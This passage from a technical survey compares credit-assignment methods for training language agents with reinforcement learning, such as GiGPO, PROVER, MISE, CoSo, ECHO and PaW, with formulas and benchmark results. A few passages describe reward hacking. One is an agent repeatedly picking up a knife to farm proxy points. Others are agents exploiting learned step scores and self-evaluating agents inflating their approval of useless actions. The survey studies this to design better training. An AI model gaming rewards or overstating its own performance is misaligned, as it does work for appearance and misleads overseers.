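They then look for environment states that occur more than once in the group, such as a web page that several attempts visited. For each visit to a state $\tilde s$, they record the action and the discounted return from that turn onwards, $R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$. The visits to $\tilde s$ form a second, smaller group, in which each action gets a step advantage:

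$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}_{\tilde s}(R)}{F}$$

Training uses the sum $A = A^E + \omega A^S$, and Feng and colleagues set $\omega = 1$ throughout. The divisor $F$ is either the group's standard deviation or 1. The method needs no extra episodes, and the additional arithmetic takes about half a second of a six-minute iteration.

One example comes from WebShop. In attempt 1, the agent clicks the second item on a page of search results, which is the wrong product. It goes back to the results, clicks the first item, which is the right one, and buys it. In attempt 2, the agent clicks "Next" on the same results page and never finds the product. If these are the only two attempts, with a reward of 10 for success, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $F = 1$, the three actions on that page get the following advantages.

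| Action on the results page | Return from that turn | $A^S$ | $A^E$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item (attempt 1) | 9.50 | +3.48 | +5.00 | +8.48 |
| Second item (attempt 1) | 8.57 | +2.55 | +5.00 | +7.55 |
| Next page (attempt 2) | 0 | −6.02 | −5.00 | −11.02 |

The clicks are ranked correctly, but the wrong click still gets a large positive advantage because it was part of a successful attempt. It scores lower than the right click only because of the discount for taking two more turns. The difference is clearer when every visit ends in success. Without attempt 2, the first item would have a step advantage of +0.46 and the second −0.46.

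GiGPO can therefore learn from groups in which every attempt succeeds, where GRPO's advantages are all zero. If every attempt fails, the returns are all zero apart from a penalty of 0.1 that Feng and colleagues give for invalid actions, so GiGPO, like GRPO, doesn't solve the problem of tasks on which the agent never succeeds.

With groups of eight, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a success rate of 86.7% on ALFWorld when trained with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. On WebShop, the rates were 65.0% and 56.8%. PPO with a critic reached only 54.4% on ALFWorld with this model, but it did slightly better than GRPO with the 7B model (80.4% against 77.6%). GiGPO also improved a vision-language agent, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 67.1% to 81.0% on Sokoban and from 86.9% to 100% on EZPoints. Removing either part of GiGPO's advantage made the results clearly worse.

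Much of this depends on states recurring. During training on ALFWorld, more than 65% of states occurred more than once. Early in training, over 20% of the step groups had ten or more visits, because an untrained agent repeats invalid actions and walks in circles. The agent's prompt also contained only the last two turns, so two visits to the same state involved nearly the same decision even if the attempts had begun differently.

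*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, cautions that these gains alone don't show which steps caused success, or that the method would work in other environments. The first point follows from the formula, because the return after an action depends on everything the agent did later, and the agent may have tried each action in a given state only once or twice. GiGPO gives a comparison of two visits to a state the same weight $\omega$ as a comparison of twenty. *AdaStep* (2026) instead calculates a separate weight for each state.

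### When step comparison helps

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO and GiGPO as baselines for a method that also trains the agent to predict observations. Which baseline scored higher varied by task. On ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO reached 87.6% and GRPO 70.0%. On search-based question answering with Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO averaged 43.9 over seven benchmarks and GiGPO 41.2. GRPO scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks with the 3B model, and also on six with the 7B model.

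*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two methods on newer models. Each table cell gives GRPO's score, then GiGPO's.

| Study | Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 / 86.7 | 56.8 / 65.0 | – |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.0 / 87.6 | 60.6 / 66.2 | – |
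| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | – | – | 43.9 / 41.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 / 90.8 | 66.5 / 73.8 | 47.9 / 45.8 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | 84.1 / 85.8 | 42.5 / 44.6 | 35.6 / 36.2 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8 / 97.0 | 45.7 / 40.9 | 40.9 / 41.8 |

GiGPO is ahead on ALFWorld in every row, probably because a simulated house has a limited number of places and agents return to them. A search agent writes its own queries, so two attempts that word the first query differently get different passages back and may never be in the same state again. Lu and colleagues also allowed at most four turns per question and ran only five attempts per group, which left few chances for two attempts to reach the same state.

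A lack of matching states explains why GiGPO wouldn't help with search, but not why it would hurt. If no states recur, every step advantage is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. However, the starting state, with only the question, always recurs. The step comparison there mostly repeats the comparison of whole attempts, so the first query gets roughly double weight. The discount also favours attempts that answer after fewer searches, which could hurt when a question needs several. This would fit the 3B model's largest gap, 39.5 against 34.4 on 2Wiki, whose questions require combining several facts. But GiGPO also scored lower on questions that need only one fact, so this is at most part of the explanation.

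Jung and colleagues' results show that the reversal isn't a fixed property of search tasks. GiGPO was slightly ahead on search with both of their models and behind on WebShop with the larger one. The differences on search are under one point. The error margins come from repeated evaluations of the trained agents rather than repeated training, so they are little help in judging whether another training run would give the same order.

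*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that recurring states matter. On FrozenLake, which has only a few squares, GiGPO made the agent much more reliable when it had few turns to finish. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO. Step comparison seems worth trying where attempts often pass through the same states, but its advantage elsewhere appears small or uncertain.

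### Testing a step by replaying from it

If states don't recur on their own, an experimenter can restore one and let the agent continue from it several times. The share of continuations that succeed directly estimates the state's value. Doing this at every turn would take a lot of computation, so Jung and colleagues' method, PROVER, tests only one short stretch of a successful attempt.

A separate language model, the judge, compares a successful attempt with the failed ones in its group and selects up to four consecutive turns that might have determined the outcome. To estimate the advantage of those turns without using the judge's opinion as a reward, the system restores the environment just before and just after them and runs eight continuations from each point. If two of eight succeed from the earlier point and six of eight from the later one, the estimated advantage is $0.75 - 0.25 =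 0.5$. The system adds positive estimates to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in those turns and ignores negative ones.

These continuations require extra sampling, so Jung and colleagues also gave GRPO the same number of additional episodes. Averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.1 with ordinary GRPO, 59.8 with GRPO plus the extra episodes and 64.4 with PROVER. The 2B model scored 54.1, 53.6 and 59.4, respectively. This is better evidence for step-level credit than most comparisons offer, because the extra episodes alone did not raise GRPO's average score.

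The comparison matches only episodes, though. PROVER's judge costs about 4 to 11 US cents per training step with the 4B model, and a step on search questions took 2.25 minutes instead of 1.39. The study did not give the other step-level methods, including GiGPO, equal budgets.

The choice of stretch also matters, as the 4B agent scored 47.9% on WebShop when the judge chose the stretches and 42.4% when they were chosen at random. The estimates are noisy. If a stretch leaves the agent's chance of success unchanged at 25%, comparing eight continuations from before it with eight from after it will still show an improvement about 39% of the time. Because the method discards negative estimates, these errors don't cancel out. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a live website.

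### Rewards for intermediate events and potential-based shaping

The simplest way to add rewards is to have a program check for useful events. The subgoal points that Zhai and colleagues gave in ALFWorld work this way, as do the points for chopping an ingredient in the cooking game. Because no model has to judge anything, the reward reliably tracks whether the event happened. But someone has to list the events in advance, and the list often leaves out useful preparation.

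Yao and colleagues pass some credit back to such preparation. If $s_i$ is the game's score at turn $i$, the reward for turn $j$ is

$$r_j = -1 + 2 \cdot \frac{s_j + \dots + s_T}{T - j + 1}$$

In a ten-turn episode where the agent's only score is 1 for chopping at turn five, turn one gets −0.8, turn five about −0.67 and every later turn −1. Picking up the knife before chopping earns slightly more than wandering around afterwards, but so does every other action the agent took before chopping.

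The main objection to added rewards is that they are proxies for success, and an agent can maximise a proxy without succeeding. For example, if a designer gives one point each time the agent picks up the knife, the agent can earn a point every other turn by repeatedly putting the knife down and picking it up again, without cooking anything.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which gives a higher number to more promising states, and adds to each step's reward the term

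$$f_t = \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If the potential is 1 while the agent holds the knife and 0 otherwise, then without discounting, picking it up earns 1 and putting it down costs 1. Going round in circles earns nothing. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t f_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The potential must also be zero when the agent runs out of turns, because otherwise the agent could keep credit for failures that looked promising.

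The guarantee has a cost for the methods in this field. Without discounting, shaping adds the same constant to every attempt in a GRPO group, so the advantages don't change at all. GiGPO's step comparison doesn't change either, because all returns from a shared state shift by the same $-\Phi(\tilde s)$. Shaping makes a difference when an algorithm evaluates an action before the episode is over, as PPO does with a low $\lambda$. There, its effect on the advantages is the same as adding $\Phi$ to the critic's estimates:

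$$r_t + f_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma\,[V + \Phi](s_{t+1}) - [V + \Phi](s_t)$$

A good potential therefore gives the critic a better starting point, but a bad one can slow learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

Most step rewards for language agents lack this guarantee because they score an action and never take the points back. Their size relative to the reward for finishing the task therefore matters a lot. In Zhai and colleagues' version of ALFWorld, an agent would have to reach fifty subgoals to earn as much as it gets for finishing the task.

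### Process reward models

A process reward model is a learned model that scores each step. Developers can train it on steps that people have labelled as good or bad, or on estimates of how often the agent succeeds after each step. During reinforcement learning, they add its scores to the reward. The scores cover far more situations than a list of events, but any mistakes in them become part of what the agent is trained to maximise. A critic used only as a baseline is safer in this respect, because its mistakes add noise without changing which behaviour earns the most reward.

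Jung and colleagues add that the scores may be inaccurate from the start, that they may become less reliable as the agent begins to behave differently from the agents in the model's training data, and that the agent may learn to exploit them.

Zhu and colleagues tested exact step rewards in FrozenLake, which is small enough to calculate the value of every move under the best possible continuation. Rewarding the agent with these values substantially reduced its dependence on a generous turn limit. BFCL has no such exact score. The study therefore supports using accurate step rewards, but they are unavailable for most real tasks.

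The same study shows why outcome rewards alone may not be enough. On DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming benchmark, GRPO training raised the reward for whole episodes by 0.331 but lowered the average quality of single steps, measured by unit tests, by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues also compared the trained Qwen3-4B with its starting version in identical situations. The trained agent chose better actions in only 46.8% of the situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake, but in 67.3% and 65.7% when they first inserted a mistake. Training had apparently made the agent better at recovering from errors but not at avoiding them. This is a mild form of degradation, and it doesn't show in the success rate as long as the agent has enough turns.

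A language model can also score steps without special training. *CriticSearch* uses a fixed model that reads the finished attempt and the correct answer, then labels each action as good or bad. In Jung and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3.5-2B scored 38.5 on search questions with this method and 35.6 with GRPO, but its success rate on WebShop was lower, at 39.2% compared with 42.5%. With the 4B model, the method beat GRPO on all three tasks. Access to the correct answer probably makes search steps easier to judge.

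### Self-evaluation after the episode

Mutual Information Self-Evaluation (MISE), a method by Yao and colleagues, has the agent judge its own actions. After an episode, the agent reads the whole trajectory and gives each action +1 if it was useful and −1 if it was not. Hindsight helps it judge actions such as taking a knife on turn two, which looks pointless until the agent chops a tomato on turn five.

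An agent trained on its own evaluations risks learning to do whatever it tends to approve of. LLaMA3-8B approved of 81% of its "inventory" actions, which only list what the agent is carrying. Training with uncalibrated self-evaluation raised these from 8.5% to 24.3% of its actions. The agent also became overconfident, approving of up to 60% of its actions while completing a far smaller share of its tasks.

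To counter this, MISE adds a calibration reward that depends on how closely the agent's opinion of the episode matches the result. Let $p_{\text{real}}$ be the share of the maximum score that the agent earned and $p_{\text{self}}$ its rating of its own actions, read as the share that it judged useful. The calibration reward is

$$r_C = 2 \cdot \text{clip}\left(1.2 - 2\,|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{self}}|,\ 0,\ 1\right) - 1$$

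The reward is +1 for a gap of up to 0.1, zero for a gap of 0.35 and −1 for a gap of 0.6 or more. For example, if the agent earns 70% of the possible score and approves of 90% of its actions, the gap is 0.2 and the reward is +0.6. This reward trains the model's evaluations, while the game's scores and the evaluations together train its actions.

Yao and colleagues motivate the calibration with an equation. They define an imaginary policy $\pi_P$ that knows the future of the episode, and split its distance from the agent's policy $\pi$ into two terms:

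$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_P(a \mid \text{past, future}) \,\|\, \pi(a \mid \text{past})\right] = I(a; \text{future} \mid \text{past}) + D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_P(a \mid \text{past}) \,\|\, \pi(a \mid \text{past})\right]$$

The first term is the mutual information between the action and the future, or how much knowing the future would change the choice of action. The second pulls the agent towards the behaviour of $\pi_P$, including any bias in the evaluations. The paper describes the training as minimising the mutual information, but the agent's policy appears only in the second term, so the equation supports calibration better than it supports the method's name.

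The results are good on long tasks. These are the completion rates of LLaMA3-8B on validation tasks:

| Training | Cooking game | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 36.1% | 28.9% |
| PPO on the environment's scores | 27.9% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| With uncalibrated self-evaluation | 28.5% | 38.9% | 30.9% |
| MISE | 34.7% | 43.4% | 31.3% |

On ScienceWorld, PPO on sparse scores had made this model worse, and adding a reward for every step turned the loss into a gain. Sparse rewards therefore seem to have been a large part of the problem here. On WebShop, where episodes last only about five turns instead of nineteen, there was little to gain. Gemma2-9B never followed WebShop's format and scored zero with every method, including when it judged its own steps.

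Performance depends heavily on the quality of the evaluations. LLaMA3-8B scored 23.7% in the cooking game with random evaluations, worse than with PPO alone, and 0.5% with reversed ones. On 764 actions that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand, MISE raised the accuracy of the model's evaluations from 67% to 72%, while training without calibration lowered it to 66%.

Calibration reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. "Inventory" still made up 14.3% of actions under MISE, well above the original 8.5%. One likely reason is that $r_C$ depends only on the overall share of approved actions. If an agent approves of its useless actions and disapproves of the same number of useful ones, that share is still perfectly calibrated.

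### Exploring the tokens that change the action

Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning (CoSo) changes which tokens the agent varies when it explores, whereas the methods so far change how much reward or credit a step gets. Feng, who was also lead author on the GiGPO paper, developed it with colleagues as a more selective alternative to the ordinary entropy bonus.

CoSo gives each token $y^i$ a weight by asking how the action would change without it:

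$$w_i = \left|P(a \mid y) - P(a \mid y \text{ with } y^i \text{ blanked out})\right|$$

A small network with about 10 million parameters estimates these probabilities. It learns to predict the parsed action from the text of the reply. The method then replaces the ordinary entropy bonus with a weighted sum,

$$H_w = \sum_i w_i\, H(y^i \mid y^{1}, \dots, y^{i-1})$$

so a token with a weight of 0.9 gets 45 times as much encouragement to vary as an equally uncertain token with a weight of 0.02. In the phone-control experiments, fewer than 10% of tokens were critical to the action, and more than 80% had weights below 0.2.

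In one test, the agent had opened a "Share" page by mistake and needed to press "Back" or "Home". Without an entropy bonus, it kept trying to tap a search bar it could not reach from there. The ordinary bonus made its outputs more varied, but much of the variation was in irrelevant words or broke the required format. With CoSo, the agent found "Home".

Adding CoSo to the training method raised average success on phone-control tasks from 64.9% to 72.9%. Adding it to RL4VLM raised the average on four card games from 45.1% to 49.3% and success on ALFWorld from 22.7% to 26.5%. Success on Points24 rose from 2.5% to 5.8%, so the agent still lost almost every game. Better exploration can make a first success more likely, but the reward remains just as sparse. No reply in these experiments was longer than 300 tokens.

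CoSo's weights can also be too low for reasoning that led to the action. CoSo blanks out one token and leaves the rest of the reply unchanged, including the action at the end. If the agent reasons that the page is wrong and therefore writes "Home", blanking out a word of that reasoning leaves "Home" in place, so the word can get a weight near zero. The weights measure how much the parsed action depends on each token in the finished reply, which can be very different from how much the token helped the model choose well. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, POAD (2024) instead divides credit among the tokens of an action as well as among successive actions.

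## Optimising over actions alone, and learning from observations

CoSo concentrates exploration on the few tokens that determine the action. Most of a trajectory consists of thoughts and observations, and "action-only" training can mean three ways of treating them. The reward may depend only on the action the environment executes. The algorithm may give the thought less weight than the action when it calculates a turn's probability. Or the training loss may leave out the observations. These choices are independent and have different effects.

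The word "action" adds to the confusion because papers about loss masks usually use it for everything the agent wrote in a turn, including the thought.

### Rewards that depend only on the action

The game in Points24 receives only the action, so a thought that misreads the cards but happens to end in the right symbol gets the same reward as a correct one. Wei and colleagues point out in *GTR* that nothing in this set-up evaluates the thought, although it is longer than the action.

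Training still changes the thoughts, however. If $z$ is the thought and $a$ the action, the log-probability of the agent's output in situation $s$ is

$$\log \pi_\theta(z, a \mid s) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$$

The advantage scales the gradient of this whole sum, so after a good result the update makes every token of the thought more likely, whether or not the reasoning was sound. If thoughts don't carry over to later turns, the average weight that a particular thought receives is

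$$\bar A(z) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)\, \hat A(s, a)$$

Training therefore favours thoughts that tend to lead to good actions, which is often what the developer wants. But two thoughts that lead to the same actions are reinforced equally on average, even if one describes the cards correctly and the other is nonsense. If the agent plays "10" whatever it has just written, its reward doesn't depend on whether its thoughts are accurate, which makes possible the thought collapse that Wei and colleagues reported.

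Thoughts still help under such a reward. When Zhai and colleagues trained the same model to write actions without thoughts, its best success rate was 26.9% instead of 89.4% on NumberLine, 29.9% instead of 50.0% on EZPoints, and 16.3% instead of 21.7% on ALFWorld. Only blackjack showed no benefit, with a success rate of 40.4% without thoughts and 40.2% with them.

### Giving thoughts less weight

Zhai and colleagues also had to decide how much the thought should count towards the probability of a turn. They multiplied its log-probability by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

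$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \leftarrow \lambda \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$$

Their reason was that the thought's log-probability would otherwise far outweigh the action's. On Points24, the thought's log-probability averaged −37.6 and the action's averaged 0.0 to one decimal place. On ALFWorld, the averages were −20.3 and −0.4.

The factor matters because their version of PPO calculates one probability ratio for the whole turn. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of each token in a 60-token thought by 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$, the ratio for the turn is $e^{0.6}$, about 1.82, far above a clipping limit of 1.2. Small changes in wording would then use up all the change that clipping allows for that turn. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the ratio is $e^{0.18}$, about 1.197, just inside the limit. GRPO training for agents usually uses a separate ratio for each token,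 so it doesn't need $\lambda$ for this purpose.

Setting $\lambda$ close to zero doesn't work either. On NumberLine, training succeeded with values from 0.3 to 0.5 but failed at 0.7 and above and at 0.1 and below. Zhai and colleagues attribute the failure at low values to the reduced influence of the reasoning, but their measurements suggest a more specific cause. Once the agent has written its thought, the probability of the action is close to 1, so the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent would have almost no gradient to learn from. Nearly all of the learning has to come from changes to the thoughts, even though the thoughts themselves are never evaluated.

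### Which tokens carry the loss

If an episode has ten turns, each with 60 tokens of thought, 10 of action and 300 of observation, it contains 3,700 tokens, excluding the initial prompt.

| Part of the trajectory | Tokens | Share | In the loss | Carried out by the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | 600 | 16.2% | Yes | No |
| Actions | 100 | 2.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Observations | 3,000 | 81.1% | No | No |

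The loss covers 19% of the tokens, and the reward depends directly on 2.7% of them. The proportions vary a lot between environments. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of command-line trajectories in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens.

The policy gradient itself gives a reason to leave the observations out. If $h_t$ is the history before turn $t$, the probability of a trajectory is

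$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The factor $P$ describes the environment and doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient of $\log p_\theta(\tau)$. Only the terms for tokens the agent wrote remain.

Without a mask, the algorithm treats the observations as if the agent had chosen them. It makes the search engine's text more probable after a successful search episode and less probable after a failed one, but neither change teaches the agent to search better. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the result "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning". *ReToolSQL* (2026) notes that an agent that queries databases would also get a reward for memorising the rows it happened to retrieve.

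These unwanted gradients can be large because a model often assigns low probability to text it did not generate. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as its reason for masking image-tool results, which can otherwise push the parameters in abnormal directions. For *Search-R1*, a method for training search agents, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that masking retrieved passages stabilises training. They apply the mask to the KL penalty as well as to the PPO or GRPO loss. In all of these methods, the observations stay in the context, so the agent can still read them.

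The argument for masking applies to losses that depend on the advantage. It doesn't rule out world modelling, which trains the agent to predict observations, because a prediction loss always pushes the agent's predictions towards what the environment returned, whether or not the attempt succeeded. World modelling uses the information that, as Thinking Machines noted, a policy-gradient update leaves unused.

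### ECHO, a prediction loss alongside GRPO

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) introduced the simplest version, ECHO, for agents that work in a computer terminal. These agents type commands, and their observations are the output, such as file listings and error messages. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, but the failed attempts also contained accurate records of what each command did.

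ECHO adds the ordinary language-modelling loss, cross-entropy, on the terminal output:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \eta\, L_{\text{env}}, \qquad L_{\text{env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observation tokens, and $\mathcal{O}'$ leaves out standard warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. GRPO already runs the model over the whole trajectory, so the extra loss needs no new episodes and no second pass. To predict a file listing, for example, the model has to track which files its earlier commands created or deleted. The hope is that this knowledge also helps it choose commands.

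The weight $\eta$ has to be small. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well, and Shrivastava and colleagues used 0.05. At 0.1, performance levelled off or declined. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into episodes whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The prediction loss treats each episode as fixed and doesn't directly reward commands with predictable output. The collapse probably happened because the two objectives share parameters.

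They trained three models for 500 steps on 8,770 tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on 100 held-out tasks like those in training, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder public benchmark of 89 tasks.

| Starting model | Held-out tasks: GRPO | Held-out tasks: ECHO | Terminal-Bench: GRPO | Terminal-Bench: ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
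| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 15,000 expert demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

The near-doubling on Terminal-Bench is based on few successes. With five attempts per task, 2.70% is 12 successes out of 445 and 5.17% is 23. The gains on held-out tasks are proportionally smaller, but they are based on more successes and appear for all three models.

ECHO taught the models to predict terminal output. On episodes recorded from a larger model, Qwen3-8B's cross-entropy per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07 for the held-out tasks, while GRPO alone hardly changed it. So an agent can get better at its tasks through action rewards without getting better at predicting what its commands will do. Qwen3-8B also learned faster with ECHO, matching GRPO's best overall score after 240 steps instead of 460. The 14B model did not learn faster, but it reached a higher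 final level.

In another experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues switched off the reward and continued training the 8B model on the prediction loss alone. Success rose by up to 10.0 percentage points on one set of Python tasks and 5.2 on a set of mixed terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a third set. For these three sets, they trained only on episodes in which every command was valid. Without that filter, an agent on difficult tasks mostly learns to predict the results of its own malformed commands.

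Zhang and colleagues ran ECHO independently, starting from models they had fine-tuned on 50,000 terminal trajectories. On Terminal-Bench, ECHO scored 5.9% with Qwen3-4B, against 5.6% for GRPO, and 9.6% with Qwen3-8B, against 12.3% for GRPO. This fits the middle row of the table, where ECHO added almost nothing on Terminal-Bench after training on expert demonstrations. ECHO may help most on that benchmark when the agent has little experience of terminals.

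### PaW, which limits what the agent has to predict

Lu and colleagues developed a more selective version of the same idea, called PaW (for "policy and world modelling"). Observations contain many unpredictable details, such as product codes in a web shop or the contents of a drawer. The tokens for these details have the highest cross-entropy loss, so they influence training the most. PaW makes three changes to reduce their influence.

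It first selects turns. For each action, it averages $-\log p$ over the action's tokens. This average is high when the agent was unsure what to do. It then keeps the 75% of turns with the highest averages, because the outcome of an uncertain choice should be more informative than the outcome of a routine one.

It also replaces the loss. If the model gives the true token a probability $p$, the loss is $1 - p$ when $p \le 0.2$ and zero otherwise. The size of the push on the model's score for that token is

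$$\text{cross-entropy: } 1 - p, \qquad \text{PaW: } p(1 - p) \ \text{ if } p \le 0.2$$

For a product code with $p = 0.01$, cross-entropy gives a push of 0.99 and PaW about 0.01. For a word with $p = 0.15$, the pushes are 0.85 and 0.13. Once a token's probability passes 0.2, PaW stops training on it. But PaW is also slow to teach a regularity to which the model initially assigns very low probability.

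Finally, the weight of the prediction loss depends on how well the agent is doing on the task. For a group of attempts with average return $\bar R$ and maximum possible return $R_{\max}$, it is

$$\eta_g = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the prediction loss has a weight of 0.75. If all eight fail, GRPO's advantages are zero, but the prediction loss has its full weight of 1, so the agent still learns from the group.

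The gains were consistent in results averaged over three training runs. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop with and without PaW, including PaW combined with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 70.0 → 77.9 | 60.6 → 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GiGPO | 87.6 → 90.4 | 66.2 → 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 77.6 → 80.6 | 66.5 → 70.5 |
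| Qwen2.5-7B | GiGPO | 90.8 → 91.8 | 73.8 → 76.7 |

On search questions, PaW added 0.9 points to GRPO's average with both the 3B and the 7B model. Training took about 2% longer. The largest gain was on WebShop, where Llama-3.2-3B's success rate rose from 4.0% with GRPO alone to 62.2% with PaW. GRPO alone had rarely found a successful purchase. With PaW, the agent learned from its failures for several steps, began to succeed occasionally, and could then learn from the reward.

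The choice of loss was essential. When Lu and colleagues replaced PaW's loss with cross-entropy, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below GRPO without any prediction. ECHO uses cross-entropy successfully, but with a weight of 0.05, and Shrivastava and colleagues saw damage at 0.1 and above. PaW's weight can reach 1, so cross-entropy may need a much smaller weight. Fixing PaW's weight at 1 while keeping its own loss lowered success less, to 75.5% on ALFWorld and 67.0% on WebShop.

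### Learning to predict before learning to act

An agent can also learn to predict observations in a separate stage, before it trains on task rewards. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduced one such method, RWML. The model reads the history and an action, reasons about what will happen, and writes a prediction of the next observation. A second model converts the prediction and the real observation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The reward is 1 if the embeddings are close enough and 0 otherwise, so a prediction can count as right even if it uses different words. GRPO then trains the predicting model on this reward.

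On ALFWorld, this stage alone raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 13.0% to 32.6%, without any reward for completing tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 81.0% when it started from the original model and 87.9% when it started from the RWML model. On $\tau^2$-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, Qwen3-8B reached 38.0% and 43.7% from the same two starting points.

By contrast, training the model on the same data to reproduce the next observation word for word lowered its success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%. A model seems to lose some of its ability to write actions when it spends a whole training stage writing observations. Later reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 80.4%, no better than reinforcement learning without the prediction stage.

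Zhang and colleagues' method, ActObs, avoids this by training on both at once. Developers normally mask observations during supervised fine-tuning as well as during reinforcement learning. ActObs removes the mask during fine-tuning, so the model learns to reproduce the expert's thoughts and commands and the terminal's output. The reinforcement learning stage then uses ordinary GRPO.

After fine-tuning, models trained with and without the mask performed about equally well, but their performance diverged during GRPO. The table gives results on Terminal-Bench as pass@k, the percentage of tasks that the agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

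| Model after GRPO | Pass@1, masked | Pass@1, ActObs | Pass@16, masked | Pass@16, ActObs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

The 4B agent solved more tasks both on a single attempt and over sixteen, while the 8B agent solved fewer on a single attempt but more over sixteen. Most of these differences are less than twice their standard error, which covers variation between attempts but not between training runs. The effect was clearer on code-editing tasks that neither stage had included, where the 4B agent's pass@1 was 13.9% with ActObs and 9.7% without.

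Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning with the mask affected the model's predictions. The gradients for imitating actions and for predicting observations pointed in similar directions at first, but soon became almost perpendicular, so progress on one no longer helped the other. By the end, the model with masked observations predicted terminal output worse than it had before any fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that training only on the agent's own tokens can reduce a model's knowledge of its environment, although the training here was imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

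The order of training matters too. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 4B model on observations for one pass and then on actions for another, it reached only 5.3% after GRPO, although this gave it as many observation targets as ActObs.

### Choosing which parts of an observation to predict

Predicting full observations during reinforcement learning doesn't always help. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO alone, GRPO with ECHO's loss, and GRPO with the paper's own method, DGS-WM, which trains the agent to predict only the useful parts of each observation.

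To find these parts, DGS-WM splits an observation into units $c_1, \dots, c_m$, such as the sentences of a retrieved passage. It then checks how well each unit alone explains what the agent wrote next. If $u$ is the agent's next response, the score of a unit is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|u|} \log \pi(u \mid h, a, c_j)$$

Suppose the question is where a film's director was born, and the agent's first search returns an article about the film. The sentence that names the director makes the agent's next query much more probable, while a sentence about ticket sales doesn't. The method keeps units that score more than half a standard deviation above the average for that observation. It also gives less weight to targets the model already predicts confidently.

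| Model | Task | GRPO | With ECHO's loss | With DGS-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Questions needing several facts | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WebShop | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Questions needing several facts | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

The drop in the first row looks less serious when the score is broken down by question set. The score is an unweighted average of four sets, one of which has only 125 questions. With ECHO's loss, the agent answered five fewer of those questions correctly, which accounts for most of the drop. Without that set, the averages are 18.8 and 18.5.

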